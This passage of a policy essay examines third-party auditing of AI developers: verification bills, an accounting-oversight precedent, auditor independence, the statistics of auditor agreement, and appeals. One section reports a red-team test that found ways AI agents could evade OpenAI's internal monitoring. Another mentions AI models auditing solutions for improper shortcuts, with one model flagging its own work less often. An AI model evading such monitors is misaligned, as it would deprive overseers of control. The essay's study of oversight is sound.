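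This arrangement can leave victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer. Certified developers would also have less legal incentive to be any safer than their certificates require. The arrangement may still be worthwhile if verifiers demand more than courts would have, but nobody can know whether they will until they have written their standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

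Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for a similar system and calls the verifiers independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which governments set safety outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

### What became of the bills

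Fathom's ideas reached the California legislature in 2025 as SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. The March version would have given developers civil immunity for harm that a certified model caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

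McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the legal protection, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for designating verification organisations and for suspending or removing them. Developers do not have to hire these organisations, which have no power under the law to order repairs or delay releases. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

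So California kept verification voluntary and removed most of the reward for it. A careful developer might still want the state to approve its auditor, perhaps to impress customers, but a careless one has a less clear reason to take part.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that, under a companion law, auditors must register with the state to sell certain AI audits in California from 1 January 2029. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

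Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026) reported that a Virginia bill would have written a verification system into the state code, but the version Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 only directs a commission to evaluate the idea. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. Fathom has urged Ohio legislators to pass HB 628, which would create another voluntary system.

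The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would give verifiers more influence. Every large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to check its compliance twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, *SB 813* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. According to Fathom, a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court for penalties or an order to stop.

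Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar division of labour that month. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A system like the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft would keep models that failed off the market.

The schemes differ most in what a developer risks by rejecting its verifier's advice:

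| Scheme | Must developers take part? | What a developer could lose by refusing a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Money in fines, and eventually its legal right to operate |
| Ball | No | Its certificate, and protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, last draft of 2025 | No | Its certificate, and the presumption that it took reasonable care |
| SB 813 as signed | No | A favourable audit to show a court or customers |
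| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | A court case, if an attorney general brings one |

Only Hadfield and Clark's scheme gives verifiers anything close to the final say, and no legislature has adopted it for AI.

### The board that inspects accountants

Desai is right to ask who audits the AI auditors. Accountants faced the same question when Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it annoyed its client.

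Andersen employees also destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

American accountants largely supervised themselves until 2002, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed. In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

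The board is a private non-profit supervised by the SEC, which appoints its members, approves its budget and rules, and hears appeals against its penalties. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and inspects most others at least once every three years. It can fine a firm, bar individual accountants or revoke a registration. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm can't punish a strict inspector by withholding money.

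The board also uses the threat of publicity to get firms to make repairs. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism confidential for twelve months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. An AI board could use the same method with auditors whose tests were too weak.

The inspection results are not very reassuring, however. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits they examined in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Even for the four largest American firms, after two decades of inspections, the figure was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor hadn't collected enough evidence to support its opinion, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also concentrate on riskier audits, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower.

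*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence than these percentages that inspection helps. It compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board inspect them and others in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors do stricter work when someone might check it.

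Firms have also tried to cheat. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which let it improve the paperwork beforehand. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this case and a separate one about cheating on training exams. An AI board should expect similar behaviour and keep its inspection plans secret for as long as possible.

### Similar boards for AI

Several groups want an equivalent for AI. Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access to the systems they want to audit. They especially want to help auditors whom the company hasn't hired, such as academics and journalists. Companies have some reason to be wary of strangers who ask for their data, but they would have less excuse to turn away accredited auditors.

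Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) worry more about standards going out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* argues that simply publishing more standards could do harm, because inconsistent rules would multiply and companies would ignore them. They want a permanent board to keep updating audit methods as AI changes, and they want audits to cover the whole development process, not only the finished product. Such a board would partly solve the attachment problem in the invented case, since it could add attachments to the required tests soon after one auditor discovered the gap.

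Brundage and colleagues focus on building up the auditing profession. They envisage both for-profit and non-profit auditors, with standards strict enough to keep audits from becoming box-ticking, and they want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering the quality of audits.

These boards would supervise auditors but leave the decision to release a model to somebody else. Similarly, the accounting board can punish an auditor for a badly supported opinion, usually long afterwards, but it doesn't decide whether the client's shares may trade. An AI board that worked this slowly would improve later audits but do little about a launch two weeks away.

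Such a board would also have few auditors to supervise at first. Thousands of accountants were already auditing companies when Congress created the accounting board, but only METR and a few others do this kind of work for AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, therefore exaggerates in describing Illinois as demanding an audit from "a profession that does not exist". But the trade associations that opposed AB 1405 told California legislators much the same, adding that AI auditing lacked the resources for complex audits. If a board set a high bar for accreditation now, only two or three organisations might pass, while a low bar could let companies hire auditors who wouldn't recognise a serious fault.

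### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. A strict verifier would lose clients, which would discourage its competitors from being strict. SB 813 forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result, but it lets the companies they assess pay them at market rates. A verifier that wants its contract renewed therefore still has an incentive to give the result its client prefers.

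Non-profit investigators also have trouble with money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens (the units in which companies charge for AI models), and that OpenAI, whose conduct was under investigation, paid for them. Few non-profits could afford such an inquiry on their own, so the company under investigation may be able to limit how deep the investigators go. The payment doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

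Hadfield and Clark answer that the government's required outcomes set a minimum standard, so verifiers can't win clients by being lax. This works well for things officials can measure, such as how many forbidden requests a model refuses. It works less well for judgements, such as whether catching an attacker within an hour is fast enough, because a verifier can defend a lenient answer. Lamoreaux's results give some support to minimum standards when inspectors check the auditors' work, though the results concern accountants whose clients still chose them.

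Another reply is that verifiers who do poor work could lose their licences. This threat is credible against small firms. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, an accounting firm whose faulty work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings, and its clients had to find new auditors. Big firms are harder to remove. Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms. When federal prosecutors charged KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to drop the charge if the firm met their conditions, partly because they feared destroying another large firm. Hadfield and Clark recognise the problem and suggest limiting each private regulator's share of the market. But the few leading AI developers may not provide enough work for several verifiers, and a government would hesitate to close one of only two.

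The remaining option is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Anthropic's policy proposals from June 2026 also suggest government or pooled funding for evaluators, but don't take the choice away from developers.

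Assigning verifiers has the best evidence of the three replies. It comes mainly from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a system that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. But assignment conflicts with Hadfield and Clark's market, because verifiers who can't win clients have less reason to cut costs or invent better tools. A government could keep some of the benefits of both by letting developers choose a verifier for routine work and assigning a different one before a major release.

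The clearinghouse also has weaknesses. Its fees would be opt-in, so a company could avoid a strict auditor by staying out, unless a law or its customers required it to take part. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, according to the proposal. An official who assigns auditors could send a lenient one to a political ally and a hostile one to a critic, which is a good reason to choose auditors at random from a list of qualified firms.

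## Can an auditor's judgement be reliable enough to bind, and who reviews it?

Choosing auditors at random stops a developer from picking a lenient one, but auditors may still judge the same model differently. If one qualified firm would fail a model and another would pass it, whether the developer may launch depends on which firm is drawn. This matters a great deal when a failing grade stops work, but hardly at all when the audit is advisory, because the developer can then reject an opinion it thinks is wrong.

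### What auditors measure and what they judge

In the invented case of the model two weeks from launch, rerunning the tests can settle how many forbidden requests get through in attachments, but not whether the gap is serious. That depends on what an attacker could do in the hour before the second system reacts, how many attackers will try, and how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator could set a rule for making this judgement, for instance that a gap is serious if more than 5% of forbidden requests succeed. Someone would still have to choose the requests and decide whether an answer that leaves out a crucial step counts as a success. But they would make these judgements earlier and apply them equally to every developer, which is fairer.

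Even the simple calculation required by New York City's law on hiring software involves judgement. The law requires a ratio comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, point out that the company first has to choose what counts as selection, such as getting an interview or the job. The auditor then has to judge whether that choice was appropriate.

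Comprehension audits, which test whether staff understand their own work, have the same difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues provide written grading rules for five areas, from design to the analysis of results. A team can get a conditional pass for "a meaningful number of minor gaps", so auditors must decide which gaps are minor and how many count as a meaningful number. In one of the paper's examples, a team passes although its engineer can't justify leaving out a strange test result. Another auditor could plausibly fail that team, because the rules also fail anyone who is "unable to explain how a key finding or process decision was made".

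Auditors would agree more often if they only ticked boxes, but their audits wouldn't necessarily be better. Ofsted, which inspects England's schools, says in *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) that a standard list of yes-or-no questions would make inspectors more consistent, but that most people wouldn't think it a good way to assess education. Likewise, two AI auditors could agree that a company has a written emergency plan without either asking whether anyone could follow it.

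### How accountants discipline a judgement

Financial auditors also rely on judgement, but they have developed ways to limit and record it. One is to grade their opinions:

| Opinion | What it means in a financial audit | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts give a fair picture | The safeguards meet the criteria |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific problem | The safeguards meet the criteria except for attachments |
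| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts mislead | The safeguards fail against most kinds of request |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | The company didn't let the auditor test the second system |

Graded audit opinions allow the consequences to fit the problem. A qualified opinion might let the developer launch with attachments disabled, while an adverse one would stop the launch.

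Accountants also ask whether an error is material, meaning that it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. Many start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned them not to rely on such a figure alone, since a much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Accountants therefore need judgement as well as a threshold. AI auditors could at least agree with the developer on how large a gap would matter before testing, when neither side knows which answer would suit it.

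When a firm audits a company listed in the United States, an experienced reviewer from outside the audit team must examine the team's main judgements, and the firm can't issue its opinion until the reviewer approves. The team's records must let an experienced outsider follow how it reached its conclusions, and must include any disagreements about important matters and how the team resolved them. If the company later changes auditors, it has to disclose its recent disagreements with the old firm, and that firm can tell the SEC if it disagrees with the company's account.

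Bodkin and colleagues borrow several of these methods. Their auditors would grade each area separately, tie every claim to evidence, and store the meeting's minutes or recording so that nobody could alter them. Requiring a second reviewer to approve each failing grade before it took effect would be a sensible addition. These precautions have limits, though, since inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many financial audits.

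### Warnings that events can test

It is usually hard to find out whether an audit opinion was right. Going-concern warnings are a partial exception. An auditor gives one when there is serious doubt that a company will survive, usually over the next year, and it later becomes clear whether the company went bankrupt.

Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, studied 572 Dutch organisations that were subject to compulsory audits and went bankrupt between 2012 and 2020. Only 62 had filed an audit opinion for the year before bankruptcy, and 39 of those opinions (63%) contained no warning. Dutch auditors issued 2,716 warnings for the financial years 2012 to 2018, and 92% were false alarms, with no bankruptcy within three years of the balance sheet date.

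Both percentages make the auditors look worse than they were. The 39 misses were only 0.03% of all the opinions without a warning, because few audited companies go bankrupt. Some auditors had seen the danger, but their opinions were never published. Deloitte privately warned the managers of the fashion company Mexx eight months before its bankruptcy, but the company filed only unaudited accounts. A company that survives a warning may also have been in real trouble until it found a new lender.

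On Bosman's figures, a company with a warning was more than twenty times as likely to go bankrupt within a year of the balance sheet date as one without. That is useful to a bank deciding whether to lend, but it would be a bad basis for closing a company, because more than nine in ten of the companies with warnings survived for at least three years.

Stricter auditors aren't necessarily more accurate. *There's No Place Like Home* found that American auditors outside the four largest firms were up to 6% more likely to issue a first warning if they worked in a state where such warnings had been relatively common the year before. The extra warnings raised the rate of false alarms without reducing the rate of misses, which suggests that the auditors were partly following local habit. The few organisations that audit frontier AI could easily develop shared habits too, and these would be harder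 to detect because AI disasters are much rarer than bankruptcies.

### Why 90% agreement may mean little

When researchers can't test a judgement against what actually happens, they usually check whether two assessors reach the same one. But the rate of agreement can be misleading if failures are rare.

Suppose two auditors each pick 10% of cases at random to fail. They both pass a case 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of cases by chance.

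A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the assessors agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. If our two auditors agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44. Among 100 cases, their decisions would look like this:

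| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Auditor A fails | 5 | 5 |

Half of the teams that auditor A failed would have passed with auditor B, so a team that failed would have good reason to ask for the other auditor.

Similar raw agreement means more when failures are common. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports an experiment in which three AI models audited 300 AI-written solutions to science problems, looking for improper shortcuts. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude agreed on 92.5% of them. Because each flagged about 26%, their kappa was 0.81. The third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, flagged 46%, so a developer assigned it as an auditor would have been nearly twice as likely to fail as with either of the others. GPT-5.2 also flagged its own solutions less often than the other models' solutions (35% compared with 42%).

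A kappa score can change substantially with the formula used or, when there are few cases, with a single rating. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven methods of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 if every disagreement counted equally, but 0.74 if small disagreements counted much less than large ones. Changing a single rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. A regulator that required auditors to reach a minimum kappa would have to specify the formula and a minimum number of cases, or auditors could choose whichever version gave them the highest score.

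### How often assessors agree

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence about safeguards. Two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one point on 97%, with a kappa of 0.58 when larger disagreements counted for more. They differed mostly when a document described a safeguard, such as scanning code for vulnerabilities, but nothing showed that the system enforced it. After discussion, ambiguous cases got the lower score.

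A one-point difference decides whether the product launches if the pass mark lies between the two scores. The rule about ambiguous cases helps because developers can predict it and because it gives them a reason to prove that a safeguard works.

People agree much less about how serious a harm is. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. Auditors should agree more than these raters did because they would have more evidence about the particular system. But if auditors have to decide whether a gap is "serious" without a definition of the word, their answers may be almost arbitrary.

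Expertise alone doesn't make auditors' judgements reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a study in which three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the responses where the stakes were highest. Their disagreement was systematic because they held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Better training would not remove that kind of disagreement. Someone with the authority to set a standard has to choose one, and this is a better job for a legislature or regulator than for an individual auditor.

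School inspectors have done much better. In Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), pairs of inspectors visited the same school on the same day and decided separately whether it was still good or needed a fuller inspection. They agreed on 22 of 24 schools, with a weighted kappa of 0.795.

The design of these inspections probably helped, because an inspector with doubts after one day could ask for more evidence and didn't have to condemn the school. Eleven schools had a fuller inspection, and six of them then received a lower grade. Both schools on which the inspectors had disagreed turned out to be still good. At one of them, both inspectors had wanted a fuller inspection, but one suspected that the school was outstanding and the other wasn't sure it was good.

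However, the study was small, with fewer than the 80 or so schools Ofsted had hoped for, and included only primary schools rated good at their previous inspection. Keeping inspectors from influencing each other is also difficult. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reports that in two cases in an earlier trial, the pair produced a single shared verdict.

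AI auditors could copy the two-stage design. One auditor's doubts would trigger a short hold and a second, closer examination, and a longer stop would need evidence from that examination. This fits the principle that an assessment should be more reliable when more depends on it, which Sims takes from American educational researchers in *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first*. The leader of a head teachers' union went further in Tes' *Ofsted reliability study* (2017), arguing that schools should get support before any penalty because the inspectors may be wrong. Giving support first is reasonable when a school is slowly getting worse, but riskier when a model has a flaw that criminals could exploit on launch day.

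### How many wrongful stops to expect

The arithmetic behind Bodkin and colleagues' 17 audits per quarter also shows how often auditors would stop work by mistake. If every team deserves to pass but auditors wrongly fail a share *w* of them, the chance of at least one wrongful failure in *n* audits is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

For *w* = 5% and *n* = 17, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. The table also covers a year of 68 audits, and a rule under which work stops only if two auditors both fail a team.

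| Wrongful failure rate | Chance of at least one in a quarter | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 97% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.25% (two auditors must agree, each wrong 5% of the time) | 4% | 16% |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two auditors make mistakes independently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. It also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, often failed together. Human auditors who share training and a grading guide will probably share some mistakes too. Requiring two votes also lets more real failures through. If each auditor recognises 80% of them, and their misses are independent, both will recognise only 64%.

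Whether so many wrongful stops are tolerable depends on what a stop costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short hold costs the developer $20 million and that a real fault would cause $1 billion of damage. The hold is then worthwhile on average even if only one failing grade in fifty is right. A ban that cost the developer $500 million would be worthwhile only if at least half were right. So a fairly unreliable judgement may justify a brief hold, although it couldn't justify a long one. The developer would still be paying for other people's safety each time the auditor was wrong, so it has a strong claim to a quick appeal.

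### The audit review board

A body that hears an appeal can decide whether the auditor was right, or only whether the auditor's judgement was reasonable. Deciding the matter afresh catches more mistakes, but it takes longer and needs reviewers who know as much as the auditor. If competent auditors often disagree, one reviewer's fresh opinion also isn't obviously better than the original. Reviewing only for reasonableness is quicker, but it means upholding some decisions that the reviewers would not have made.

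In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, the team sees a draft of the report and can request corrections before the auditors finish it. If the team or its managers still disagree, they can appeal to an audit review board. The board considers the notes or recording of the original meeting and normally meets both the team and the auditors. It may also have different auditors conduct a fresh audit.

Bodkin and colleagues have a good reason for discouraging fresh audits. Repeating a test of a safety filter gives equally good evidence, but a team that has failed a comprehension audit will have studied its work before the next one, so the second result is weaker evidence. The board would therefore rely mainly on the original record.

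The proposal doesn't say whether the board should judge if a grade was right or only if it was reasonable. Relying on the record favours judging reasonableness, but the power to order a new audit makes sense only if the board may judge whether the grade was right. A sensible compromise would be for the board to overturn a grade if the auditors misunderstood the facts, but otherwise to uphold any judgement a competent auditor could have reached.

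Restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so any delay hurts the developer. In the invented case, the developer would have missed its launch date if the board had taken three weeks to overturn a mistaken finding. A deadline for the board is therefore as important as its membership. An internal team could decide within days, but its members might work for the executives who promised the launch. An accrediting body would be more independent of the company, but it might be reluctant to admit that an auditor it had approved was wrong. A regulator would have the least stake in either side but would probably be the slowest.

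The appeal also corrects only mistaken failures, because a team that wrongly passes has no reason to complain and the people at risk will never hear about the mistake. An auditor who dislikes being overruled could avoid it by passing every team. The board is supposed to watch for auditors whose standards drift, and it could do this better by having a second auditor recheck a random sample of passes.

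### Appeals against notified bodies

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure against decisions by notified bodies, the EU's private certifiers, but covers appeals in a single sentence. A notified body must also give reasons if it suspends, restricts or withdraws a certificate, so the developer at least has something specific to dispute.

The article leaves out most of what a developer would want to know about an appeal, including who hears it, the deadline, and whether the reviewer decides if the original decision was right or if it was reasonable. In other kinds of certification, the certifier usually hears the first appeal itself, using people who took no part in the original decision. These reviewers have the expertise to judge whether their colleague was right, but also a reason to protect their employer's reputation.

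A developer appealing against a refusal can't sell its system during the appeal, because it doesn't have the certificate. Article 44 doesn't say whether a withdrawn certificate remains valid during an appeal. If it does, the people who use the system, rather than the developer, bear the risk of delay. No one can yet say how this works in practice, because the requirements that notified bodies would check don't apply yet.

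The article improves on the comprehension-audit scheme in one way, by expressly covering decisions about certificates that a notified body has issued, so somebody might be able to challenge a pass. But it doesn't state that a competitor, a customer or a consumer group may do so.

### Review by a court

Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when American judges review the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. Plausibility is easier to judge, and judges have little choice if they can't follow the science. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

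Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 narrowed this deference. In *Loper Bright*, the court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of the law. If a statute banned models that pose an "unreasonable risk", judges would decide for themselves what those words mean, though they would probably still defer to the agency on what its tests showed. In *Jarkesy*, the court moved some civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to ordinary courts with juries. A developer facing a large fine might therefore be able to have a jury decide whether it was at fault.

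European judges tend to overturn complex technical assessments only for clear errors. If an auditor's power comes from a contract rather than a law, a court would mostly ask whether the auditor followed the contract.

An official decision normally stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, so the developer may have to wait a year or more to launch. If the judge suspends the decision, the model goes on sale and the public bears the risk until the case ends. Courts are too slow to settle most arguments about a launch, but knowing they may have to defend a decision in court should make regulators more careful.

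Caputo proposes a standard called "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their own AI tools. The standard is meant for governments that use AI, but judges could apply the same idea when a developer appeals against an auditor's judgement. They would check whether the auditor had suitable evidence, applied the published criteria, recorded disagreements and had a second reviewer, which they can do without understanding neural networks. The danger is that auditors would write reports to withstand lawsuits, and Caputo counts defensive documentation among the drawbacks of existing procedures.

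### What would settle the matter

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial that would provide the first direct evidence for comprehension audits. Two auditors would grade each area separately before comparing notes. The trial would succeed on this measure if they agreed on at least 90% of the grades and, at least 90% of the time, on whether an area contains any minor gaps.

The target for grades is weak because Bodkin and colleagues expect serious failures to be rare, and two auditors who passed everybody would agree 100% of the time. If each gave a failing grade 10% of the time, they could meet the target with a kappa of only 0.44. The target for minor gaps is harder to meet by chance. If each auditor found gaps in half the areas, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 90% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.8. The trial's results should therefore include kappa for both targets and how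 often each auditor failed a team.

The two auditors would also conduct the audits together, so they would hear the same answers to the same questions. Their agreement couldn't show whether another pair would have asked about the fault. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) suggests a more demanding study, in which several auditors assess the same system and researchers compare each auditor's scope, evidence, tests, findings and conclusions. This would cost several times as much as a single audit, but it would show at which stage the auditors begin to differ.

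Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the auditors were right, because they might all miss the same problems. To test accuracy, researchers would need cases with known answers. They could plant faults in some systems and leave others alone, or mix engineers who built a component with engineers who had only read a summary of it. They could then count how often auditors missed a real problem and how often they failed a sound team.

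Showing that auditors rarely fail sound teams takes many cases. Auditors would have to pass 59 sound teams in a row to show with 95% confidence that they wrongly fail fewer than 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and 299 in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. The proposed trial has 22 audits, which is too few to show either.

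## Are audit findings acted on when nobody has to obey them?

Unreliable auditors do less damage if companies may overrule them. But an advisory audit is useful only if the company acts on it voluntarily. People who are content with advisory audits expect companies usually will, because published faults are embarrassing and even private ones are worth fixing. Skeptics expect companies to fix the faults that are cheap to fix and explain away the rest.

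A company's good record on small repairs is only weak evidence that it would postpone a release on an auditor's advice. Repairing a fault or correcting a public statement usually costs little, while postponing a release can cost a great deal.

### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI has a system that monitors the AI agents its staff use for signs of unwanted behaviour. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two employees of AI safety organisations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could get around it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe unusually deep access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

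METR found several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring. Up to a quarter of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was outside the monitoring system's reach, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

The testers gave OpenAI a 61-page report, which the company was legally free to ignore. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses, though METR hasn't checked this. A week after METR published its account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a wider system, which now covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

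This is probably a success for advisory auditing, but it is hard to know how much the auditors contributed. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. The hack of Hugging Face had also given OpenAI its own reasons to watch its agents more closely. The company might have been monitoring its training runs by October even without an outside audit.

Anthropic's response to a similar exercise in March is harder to judge. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed some of the flaws a METR employee found, and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's published risk report. It is less clear whether Anthropic fixed the others. The public can't calculate what share of the findings led to a repair in either case, because it doesn't see the full list.

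### Anthropic and its own threshold

METR's dispute with Anthropic was over a judgement, so a software fix could not settle it. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this means making two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year, which is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

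Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was less confident in the private version, which METR also read. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

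The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading about how much room was left. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR was not clearly accusing Anthropic of an error. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

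*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a longer study that accompanied the review. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

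Anthropic could reject all of this, and it could also decide how much of METR's reasoning the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, because faster development may be dangerous, which is also why METR's findings were worrying. But the redactions also make it hard for anyone else to dispute Anthropic's threshold.

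METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Its terms vary between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review of the August report's section on misaligned models. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, readers who see only the reviews a company allowed can't tell whether it blocked others.

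Anthropic then changed its public position in documents for its stock-market listing. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. METR published on 5 November, and AP (2026) reported the headline estimate the same day. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold and removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

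The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings before publication, so it presumably knew roughly what they were when it revised the filing on 2 November. But the company said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore reached a conclusion close to METR's without accepting that its own August report had been wrong.

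Securities law may explain some of the change. Anthropic could lawfully ignore METR's review, but investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, and the review would have made it easier for them to argue that an outdated statement about the threshold was misleading.

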